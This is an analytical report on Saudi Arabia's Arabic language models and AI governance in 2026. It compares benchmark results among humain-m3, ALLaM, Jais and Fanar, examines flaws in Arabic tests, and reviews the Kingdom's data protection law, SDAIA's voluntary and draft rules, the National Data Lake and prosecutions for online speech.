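HUMAIN has published the most favourable result, an average of 89.37% for humain-m3 on seven public Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026) gives 87.30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and reports that humain-m3 came first on five of the seven tests. Both American companies have since released newer models, so humain-m3 may no longer lead.

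The comparison with MiniMax's own M3 is more informative. M3 averaged about 80.3% on the same tests, nine points below humain-m3, so the additional Arabic training removed almost half of the errors. This is good evidence that extending a strong foreign model works, but much weaker evidence of Saudi skill in model development, because MiniMax developed the base model.

The best-known outside comparison is *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), a public ranking from Stanford researchers and the company Arabic.AI. It used seven sets of questions on subjects such as school knowledge, grammar and safety, with at most 1,000 questions from each subset. Arabic.AI's own model came first overall and on six of the seven sets. The best model with published weights was Qwen3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an average of 0.786 on a scale from 0 to 1.

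Open models built specifically for Arabic did worse than general ones in this comparison. Mai and colleagues point out that the Arabic models' age may explain this, since the newest family among them dated from October 2024. They therefore cannot have included the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM in HUMAIN Chat, so their poor results are not evidence about the Kingdom's main product.

Arabic.AI, whose model came first in HELM Arabic, was founded in the UAE, so that result counts against the Saudi claim. HUMAIN bought a stake in the company in September 2026 for an undisclosed amount, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). The two companies will work together on translation, digitising archives and software that reads contracts and tenders. The stake gives HUMAIN access to good Arabic technology, but the model was still developed outside Saudi Arabia.

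*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of the three Gulf countries' models on culture. The 7-billion-parameter version of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM scored between 0.37 and 0.49 on the study's measures, where 1 is the maximum. The UAE's Jais-2-8B scored between 0.65 and 0.77, and Qatar's Fanar-1-9B between 0.35 and 0.57. The strongest models, apparently general-purpose ones, scored above 0.9 on most measures. The Jais 2 family is newer than this version of ALLaM, so the gap between the two may partly reflect two years of progress in the field.

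ALLaM did better at poetry in *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026), which tested small models on restoring, writing and continuing poems in standard Arabic and dialects. ALLaM and Qwen were ahead of Fanar and Llama at first, and ALLaM was judged the best after all the models received extra training on poems. Its lead was less clear in the automatic scores. ALLaM's rhyme score for new poems rose from 14.4% to about 55%, slightly above Llama's, but Llama rhymed better when it restored or continued a poem. The results suggest that ALLaM is a good base for further training in Arabic.

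For larger models, *Fanar 2.0* (2026) compares Qatar's 27-billion-parameter model with others. Jais-2-70B was ahead on two tests of Arabic knowledge, as expected from its size, while Fanar had the best results of the models tested on several dialect tests. Fanar's developers ran these tests themselves. TII is also working on dialects, and *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presented a model for the Emirati dialect in October.

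The table sets selected scores from 2026 side by side. They are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Comparison | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar | General models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Arabic tests, average (Wallstreetcn) | humain-m3, developed by MiniMax: 89.4% | – | – | Claude Opus 5: 87.3%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 87.3% |
| Culture in dialogues, range (*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*) | ALLaM-7B: 0.37–0.49 | Jais-2-8B: 0.65–0.77 | Fanar-1-9B: 0.35–0.57 | Above 0.9 on most measures |
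| Rhyme in new poems, before extra training (*Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects*) | ALLaM-7B: 14.4% | – | Fanar-1-9B: 7.1% | Llama 3 8B: 22.4% |
| Two tests of Arabic knowledge (*Fanar 2.0*) | – | Jais-2-70B: 69.0 and 79.0 | Fanar-27B: 67.4 and 74.7 | – |

No one independent of the developers seems to have tested the best Saudi, Emirati and Qatari models on the same questions. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, the nearest thing to a study of that model, tested it through HUMAIN Chat, as a customer would use it. It used 23 prompts, each repeated five times, and three American models graded the answers. The prompts covered standard Arabic, five dialects, reasoning and attempts to provoke unsafe answers, with only a few prompts for each. All 115 answers came from ALLaM, so the study does not show how it compares with rival models.

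Saudi Arabia is clearly among the leading Arab countries in this field, along with Qatar and the UAE. The announcement is right if "a leading position" means one of the top few, but the published scores do not support a claim to first place, and the UAE has at least as good a case for it.

### Where Arabic tests go wrong

Many questions in Arabic tests are faulty. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) checked 14 collections of test questions for QIMMA, a ranking by TII. Two language models graded every question against ten criteria, and native speakers reviewed the doubtful ones. The faults included wrong answer keys, unreadable text, questions about missing tables, and questions that treated a stereotype about a nation or gender as the correct answer.

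The researchers discarded only about 1% of the questions outside the programming tests. They discarded 3% of ArabicMMLU, the widely used collection of school exam questions, and more than 80% of the questions in some of its subjects. If HUMAIN's seven tests included ArabicMMLU, which is likely, faulty questions could affect a two-point lead. They would not necessarily favour humain-m3, because a wrong answer key usually lowers every good model's score by the same amount.

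Leaked questions are a bigger concern for that result. All seven tests are public, and a trillion tokens of Arabic text could easily contain some of their questions and answers. A model that has seen an answer can repeat it without being able to solve a similar problem. HUMAIN's press release does not mention checking for leaked questions. BALSAM, another Arabic ranking, uses private questions for this reason, so a good result there would be more convincing.

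Only about half of BALSAM's material is native Arabic. This is a weakness because translated questions keep their foreign subject matter. A model can do well on a translated question about American law and still know little about Saudi courts. One of HELM Arabic's seven collections is translated. QIMMA is over 99% native Arabic, apart from its programming tasks, and includes a Saudi aptitude exam and questions on Saudi law.

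Developers also run or help run many of the tests. Arabic.AI helped produce the ranking that it topped, and TII makes both the Falcon models and QIMMA. *ABBL* describes a benchmark that SILMA.AI, another model developer, built because existing tests were not reliable enough for its business decisions. Developers have the expertise and need good tests, so their involvement does not prove bias. Publishing every question and answer, as HELM Arabic and QIMMA do, lets rivals look for mistakes.

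Small choices of method can also change a ranking. Mai and colleagues switched off the "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and excluded models that could not run without it. That made the conditions more equal, but a customer would normally leave the mode on. In June 2026 they fixed a bug that had omitted the reading passages for some questions, and the fix changed some scores slightly.

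Even a perfectly designed exam would not show whether a model is useful. A citizen who complains to a ministry may write in dialect, misspell words, mix in English and omit the main fact. The employee handling the complaint needs a model that asks for the missing fact and finds the right rule, which few multiple-choice questions test. A ministry would learn more from a trial on past complaints, in which staff judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them, than from another average score.

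### Whether the Kingdom needs its own model

According to MCIT, Alswaha has argued that advanced Arabic models close an "algorithmic gap" for more than 400 million speakers. That argument was strong when general models handled Arabic badly, but is weaker now that American models score above 87% on the tests HUMAIN chose. Dialects may still be a problem.

Control is a better argument for Saudi-built models. A government that uses a foreign company's model over the internet sends data abroad and can lose access without warning. Wallstreetcn gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, which an American export-control order cut off in June 2026, days after its release. Global service returned in July. A three-week interruption would be a serious problem for a hospital or court that relied on the model.

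The reply is that control requires a model the Kingdom can run on its own computers, whoever trained it. Once HUMAIN has a foreign model's weights, it can keep the data in Saudi Arabia and continue to run the model even if relations with the developer break down. Many governments seem to have accepted this reasoning. According to Wallstreetcn, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, found that the number of national projects built on open models more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026.

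HUMAIN still depends partly on foreign technology. It planned to release humain-m3 under MiniMax's licence, so the Chinese company sets the terms for its use, and HUMAIN may need a new base model from abroad for the next improvement. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes that the Kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. HUMAIN's data centres need chips that the United States licenses, so using a Chinese model could become a problem if Washington objected. A model trained entirely in Saudi Arabia would not be bound by MiniMax's licence but would still need the chips.

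Supporters of national models also point to local knowledge. Wallstreetcn cites a Korean study in which leading models had to search Korean websites and check what they found. The models scored between 30% and 46% on the human-verified questions. This shows that such tasks are hard, but showing that a national model does them better would require a Korean model's score on the same questions.

Local norms are harder to test because people disagree about the right answer. Bari and colleagues wanted ALLaM to support the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world and warned that models trained mainly on English could make cultures more alike. But a Saudi, a Lebanese and a Moroccan may want different answers about religion or family life, and a state-owned company also has to follow Saudi rules on content. Reflecting local norms does not require training a model from scratch, because HUMAIN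 can adjust a foreign model's answers with a fairly small set of examples, as SDAIA did with Llama 2.

The best remaining reason to build models in Saudi Arabia is the skill people gain by doing it. SDAIA's researchers had to choose the data, repair a vocabulary and find out why training runs failed, and people who have done this can judge what a foreign supplier offers. They would learn much less by ordering a finished model from MiniMax. HUMAIN says it is still developing ALLaM, which could preserve that expertise even if most of HUMAIN's customers use other models.

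## Laws, guidelines and documented cases: the claim of responsible use

Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI and does not appear to have adopted one in 2026. The main binding rules come from its data protection law, which SDAIA enforces against private organisations but which broadly exempts state bodies. Most of what officials cite as AI governance is voluntary guidance. In April SDAIA proposed much stricter rules, including a ban on the most dangerous systems, but they still seemed to be a draft in August. Human-rights organisations have documented long prison sentences for online posts, though the best-known cases do not show that the authorities used AI to find the posts.

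### What is binding and what is not

Abdulrahman Al-Habib, an SDAIA adviser, said in September that the Kingdom had developed more than 12 tools to regulate AI and encourage its responsible use, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Whether these tools are binding matters more than how many there are. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes SDAIA's documents as non-binding unless they are linked to an enforceable law. It lists seven SDAIA frameworks and guidelines, two of which describe jobs and university degrees in AI.

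| Instrument | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Binding | Fully enforceable since September 2024 |
| Copyright Law | Binding | In force since 12 August 2026 |
| AI ethics principles, guidance on generative AI and deepfakes | Voluntary | Published |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Published in 2026 |
| Responsible AI Policy | Would be mandatory, in phases | Draft, consultation closed in May 2026 |
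| AI-First Policy | Unclear | Draft, 2026 |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | Guidance | Draft, July 2026 |
| Global AI Hub Law | Would be binding | Draft, April 2025 |

The Copyright Law, which replaced a law from 2003, is the only new statute of 2026 that clearly deals with AI. The Cabinet approved it on 27 January (Baker McKenzie, 2026), six weeks before it named the Year of AI. The new law lets developers copy published works to build AI products. Gowling WLG explains that the work must have been lawfully published, the developer must have acquired its copy lawfully, and it may copy only what it needs. A company training an Arabic model would therefore not need the publisher's permission to copy a novel it had bought, but it could not use a pirated copy. HUMAIN probably welcomes the change, but the law does little to control what AI developers build.

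Other binding rules apply to AI indirectly. The National Cybersecurity Authority sets security controls that cover AI systems in the organisations it regulates, and the central bank and the food and drug authority have rules for their own sectors. HUMAIN also has to meet the security and reporting conditions that the US government sets for its American chips.

### What the data protection law requires

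The English text of Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025) covers any operation on personal data, manual or automated. It therefore applies when a company trains a model on customer records or uses one to score loan applicants. It also applies to foreign organisations that handle data about people living in the Kingdom. An organisation normally needs a person's consent to process their data. It may collect only what its purpose requires and must report breaches to the regulator. People can see their data, have mistakes corrected and ask for it to be destroyed.

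The law has no article on decisions made by AI, such as one giving people the right to have a human review a refused loan. It leaves many details to SDAIA's regulations, which can add duties beyond those in the law.

State bodies have much more freedom. They can process data without consent for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements. They can also collect data from third parties, or use it for a new purpose, when the public interest or another law requires it. A company may give data to a public body on similar grounds. For example, a telephone company could give a ministry a customer's records without the customer's consent, and this law would not require a court order. The law's definitions do not include "security purposes" or "public interest", so much depends on how officials interpret them.

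An organisation must refuse people access to their own data if disclosure would harm "the reputation of the Kingdom", which is an unusual ground for a privacy law. For instance, a data breach at a ministry could embarrass the Kingdom, and the people affected would have the strongest reason to ask what data the ministry held.

The penalties are also lighter for the state. Anyone who discloses sensitive data, such as health records or religious beliefs, to harm someone or benefit personally faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 3 million riyals ($800,000), or both. Other violations carry a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million), which can double for a repeat offence. The English text applies these fines to persons with a "special natural or legal capacity". "Special" is probably a mistranslation, because the Arabic word *khassa* also means "private". If it means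 "private" here, SDAIA's committees can fine a shop or a bank but not a ministry. Public bodies instead discipline their own employees, and anyone who suffers damage can sue for compensation.

Many countries exempt security work from their data protection laws. The Saudi exemptions are more worrying because no regulator outside the government checks how officials use them. SDAIA, which supervises the law, is a state body with large data systems.

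### The enforcement record

SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions in 2025 that found violations and imposed penalties, Okaz reports. The violations included collecting or disclosing personal data unlawfully, protecting it poorly and sending advertising without consent. So the law is in use, but the same can't be said of SDAIA's voluntary principles. SDAIA did not name the organisations or give the size of the fines, which could total anywhere from close to zero, if most decisions were warnings, to 240 million riyals ($64 million), if every decision carried the maximum for a first offence.

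The statement also does not mention AI. All 48 cases could involve violations that do not require it, such as sending unwanted advertisements or losing customer files. To show that the law restrains AI, SDAIA would need to publish a decision about its use, for example in a case where a company trained a model on its customers' messages.

Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) describes a fast procedure. An organisation has five days to answer an allegation, and it can see the full claim only after its representative proves their authority through an online platform. The committees can demand confidential records and appoint experts. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to a court. The law firm sells help with such cases, so it has some reason to stress the danger, but the deadlines are short.

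SDAIA's president sets up the committees, writes their rules and approves their decisions personally or through a delegate. This weakens Clyde & Co's description of the committees as independent, though their members serve fixed terms and include technical and legal specialists. The court that hears appeals is a better safeguard, at least for companies that can afford to use it.

### SDAIA's voluntary guidance

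SDAIA published its AI ethics principles in 2022. They cover subjects such as fairness, privacy, safety and human oversight, and apply to anyone who builds or uses AI in the Kingdom. CMS classes them as non-binding, although the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that they describe SDAIA as an enforcement authority and require organisations to nominate people for ethics roles. An organisation that ignores the principles would face a penalty only if it also broke a law.

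The guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, comes in two versions. The public version explains problems such as bias and false answers. The stricter government version bars restricted data from AI tools and calls for employees to review every output. If two thirds of government workers use AI daily, as Public First found, they have many outputs to review. Inspecting a few ministries' records would show whether they do so.

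The main addition in 2026 was the National AI Risk Management Framework. Gowling WLG dates it to April, while Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported its launch in July, so SDAIA probably published the document first and publicised it later. Under the framework, which Gowling WLG calls "a flexible, practical guide", an organisation should describe its system, list and score the risks, decide what to do about each one, and keep monitoring after deployment.

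An organisation scores a harm by multiplying its likelihood, rated from 1 (less than 1% a year) to 4 (50% or more), by its impact, rated from 1 (low) to 4 (catastrophic). According to Gowling WLG, a score of 1–2 is low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high and 16 catastrophic. This is simple enough for a manager without technical training to use, but it can hide serious risks. A system with a 40% chance each year of causing a catastrophe would score 3 × 4 = 12, which is in the "high" band. A medium-impact harm that was almost certain to happen would score 8 and land in the same band. A catastrophic harm with less than a 1% chance of happening each year would score 4, the same as a low-impact harm that was almost certain.

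In the framework's worked example, a government agency uses a language model to draft reports. A person checks each draft, and staff may not enter sensitive information. The example still lists eight risks, all rated medium. The exercise is sensible and would probably help an agency catch some mistakes before launch. But the organisation scores itself, and it may accept a remaining risk that falls within agreed limits.

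Gowling WLG and DGA Group expect the voluntary documents to shape later rules or enforcement. This is plausible because the risk tiers in SDAIA's draft policy follow a similar approach. The World Bank argues in its 2026 report that voluntary standards are a good starting point for trustworthy AI, but that market forces may not be enough. It also warns of rules that offer protection only on paper, which is the main danger for a country with this many guidelines.

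### The drafts

The proposed Responsible AI Policy would change the current rules most. SDAIA consulted on it from 3 April to 3 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). The policy would sort AI systems into four tiers: critical, high, limited, and minimal or negligible risk. It would ban the release of critical-risk systems. Developers of high-risk systems would have to send SDAIA safety reports and test results and wait for its approval. SDAIA could also suspend critical and high-risk systems. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and for organisations in high-risk sectors.

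The draft covers government bodies too. In principle SDAIA could stop a ministry from releasing a dangerous system, which goes further than the data protection law. But SDAIA builds government AI systems itself, so it would sometimes have to judge its own work.

Digital Policy Alert reports that the draft would require AI services to get new, explicit consent before reusing someone's personal data to train a model. The existing law allows organisations to use publicly available data for new purposes without consent. If the draft rule covers such data, developers could no longer train on Saudis' public social media posts without consent. That would protect privacy but make Arabic dialect text, which is already scarce, harder to get.

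It is slightly unclear whether the Responsible AI Policy is still a draft. In July DGA Group listed it without the word "draft", which it used for the AI-First Policy and others. In August Digital Policy Alert still gave the policy's status as "processing consultation". Digital Policy Alert is probably right, since it tracks each instrument step by step, while DGA Group was summarising many at once. SDAIA could have adopted the policy since then, but it would surely have publicised a step that suited the Year of AI so well.

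The draft AI-First Policy, by contrast, would make AI adoption a top priority for government bodies, according to DGA Group. The two drafts do not formally conflict, but an official with an adoption target to meet and a safety report to write may be tempted to rush the report. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026), released for consultation in July, would add advice on protecting AI systems from attack.

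The draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 is about "data embassies", facilities where foreign governments or companies could store data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws. A European company might then rent Saudi computing without putting its customers' data under Saudi law. This would help HUMAIN and other data-centre owners find foreign customers. Despite its name, the draft does not regulate AI systems or models, CMS notes, and it had not become law by the time of the guide.

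### What the international memberships require

Saudi Arabia joined the OECD-hosted Global Partnership on AI, which began with the G7 group of large economies, early in 2026, according to Middle East AI News. Its members support the OECD's AI principles, which are a recommendation, not a treaty. Membership lets Saudi officials take part in discussions and exposes them to questions from other governments, but nobody can penalise the Kingdom for breaking the principles. According to CMS, Saudi rules do not formally incorporate the OECD principles, though SDAIA's own principles largely overlap with them.

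The UNESCO-sponsored centre in Riyadh is the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE). The Cabinet created it in July 2023, and UNESCO made it a Category 2 centre that November. A Category 2 centre works with UNESCO but is legally separate from it, and the host country normally pays for it. UNESCO has more than 100 such centres.

ICAIRE works on AI research, awareness of ethics, education in developing countries and policy advice. One of its programmes teaches AI skills to women around the world. None of this gives it power over how a Saudi ministry or company uses AI. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*, the Cabinet gave ICAIRE legal, financial and administrative independence in August 2026, almost five months after SPA had listed the centre among the Kingdom's achievements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework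 for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reports that SDAIA's president responded that his authority was working closely with the centre. Close cooperation may help ICAIRE's research, but it makes public criticism of SDAIA less likely.

An SDAIA spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, told Al-Eqtisadiah that the Kingdom had become a key partner in developing AI ethics and governance, and pointed to its early start in 2021. The claim is fair as far as hosting and drafting go. Middle East AI News says that Saudi Arabia was among the first countries to adopt UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it together in November 2021. The recommendation says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is not binding, but the Kingdom has publicly accepted it, so outsiders can judge the Kingdom against it.

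### The National Data Lake

According to the announcement, the National Data Lake integrates more than 430 government systems. A data lake is a central store into which many organisations copy their data in its original form. The government's page *National Data Bank* describes the Saudi one as a repository that brings separate national data together in one place. The Lake is part of the National Data Bank, which also includes a catalogue of what data exists, laboratories for testing ideas on the Lake's data, and the Data Marketplace, a platform through which government bodies share data with one another.

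The number of connected systems has grown quickly. In 2024, an entry published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, listed 40 government agencies and more than 2,000 datasets for the Lake. The Buzz Business' *How SDAIA is crafting Saudi’s data-driven future* gives more than 240 systems for the National Data Bank as a whole. These counts use different units, and a "system" could be as large as the national register of residents or as small as a ministry's parking permits. They show that SDAIA has connected more of the government, but not how much of the data is personal or how often anyone uses it.

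The World Bank's report appears to describe the Data Marketplace rather than the Lake. In MCIT's summary, the report praises an SDAIA platform that connects more than 60 government bodies while their data stays in their own systems, whereas a data lake gathers data in one place. ITU lists the Marketplace separately from the Lake, with more than 200 APIs, which let one computer system request data from another.

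This is less certain because the Lake itself reportedly drew on more than 60 bodies in 2024. The World Bank may have meant the whole National Data Bank, or MCIT may have shortened the description too much. MCIT's article does not name the platform. Most likely, the Lake and the platform the World Bank described are separate parts of one SDAIA programme. If so, the World Bank's praise for leaving data where it is does not apply to the Lake.

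The difference matters for privacy. Suppose one ministry holds a woman's medical records, another her tax returns and a third her travel history. With an exchange platform, an official who wants all three has to send three requests, and each ministry can refuse or record the request. A lake may already hold copies of all three, and an official with enough access can combine them without asking anyone. A thief who breaks in also gets much more at once. Corrections are also harder to carry through, because when a ministry fixes a mistake, the law requires it to inform the other bodies that received the data, but the copy in the lake stays wrong until someone updates it.

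Central storage lets SDAIA protect one system better than dozens of small agencies could protect theirs, and log every search. An exchange can also expose nearly as much data as a lake, if ministries approve every request automatically. Saudi law permits either design, because it lets public bodies reuse and share data in the public interest. To judge the Lake, an outsider would need its access rules, the number of officials who can search it and the results of an audit. SDAIA could release these without exposing anyone's data.

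The World Bank also has some ties to Saudi Arabia. Besides the Saudi minister's seat on its advisory panel, it ran a five-day programme on data and AI governance with SDAIA in Belgium and Germany in June 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi delegation explores global best practices in AI governance* (2026). The same World Bank report has a section on citizens and the state headed "AI strengthens the state's hand, for better or worse".

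### Surveillance and prosecutions for online speech

Saudi Arabia prosecutes online speech mainly under the Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 and the counter-terrorism law of 2017, which both define some offences loosely enough to cover criticism of the government. The best-documented cases predate the Year of AI, so they are evidence about Saudi institutions but not about any effect of the designation.

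Saudi authorities arrested Salma al-Shehab, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds, in January 2021 while she was on holiday in the Kingdom. A court sentenced her to six years in prison over her activity on Twitter, where she had followed dissidents and shared their posts. In August 2022 an appeal court raised the sentence to 34 years. Later rulings reduced it, and she left prison in February 2025. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found in 2023 that her detention was arbitrary.

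In August 2023, Human Rights Watch reported, based on court documents, that a court had sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for his posts on X and his activity on YouTube. His two X accounts had ten followers in total. A court later overturned the death sentence, and in September 2024 he received a 30-year prison sentence.

Almost nobody read his account, but the authorities could have found it with software that scans posts for criticism, through an informer, or on his phone after arresting him for something else. The Guardian reported that a Twitter user had told al-Shehab he had reported her through Kollona Amn, an app for reporting offences to the Saudi police. It is unclear whether the police acted on his report. In both cases, the use of AI is an inference, and the prosecutions would have been possible without it.

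Other investigations have found different methods of surveillance. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, was infected with Pegasus spyware, and linked the operator to Saudi Arabia. It had traced an infected phone through internet traffic and matched the phone's movements between networks to his daily routine. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Spyware and employees with access to accounts can reveal private messages, unlike a program that reads public posts.

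The use of AI in crowd control is better documented. SDAIA has publicised Baseer, a platform that analyses camera images to track the density and movement of crowds at the holy sites in Mecca. This is a good use of the technology, since crushes have killed many pilgrims there. Similar cameras could help identify people at a protest. Baseer shows that the state has the equipment and skill to do this, but not that it has done so.

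The Crown Prince gave the clearest official reply on al-Ghamdi in a Fox News interview in September 2023, when he confirmed the death sentence and called it shameful. He blamed bad laws, said the government was changing them, and argued that he could not tell a judge to ignore the law. The appeal court dropped the death penalty, but the 30-year sentence that followed suggests that the laws, or the way judges apply them, had not changed much.

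Rights organisations learn about a case when a family or lawyer talks to them or a court document leaks, and many families keep quiet in the hope of a lighter sentence, so the known cases cannot show how common such prosecutions are. They are still much better evidence of how the state treats its critics than SDAIA's principles are, because they record what courts did. The data protection law is better evidence of how the state treats companies, since 48 organisations received penalties in a year. The law now gives Saudi citizens some protection from shops that send unwanted advertisements, but little from security agencies that want to read their data.
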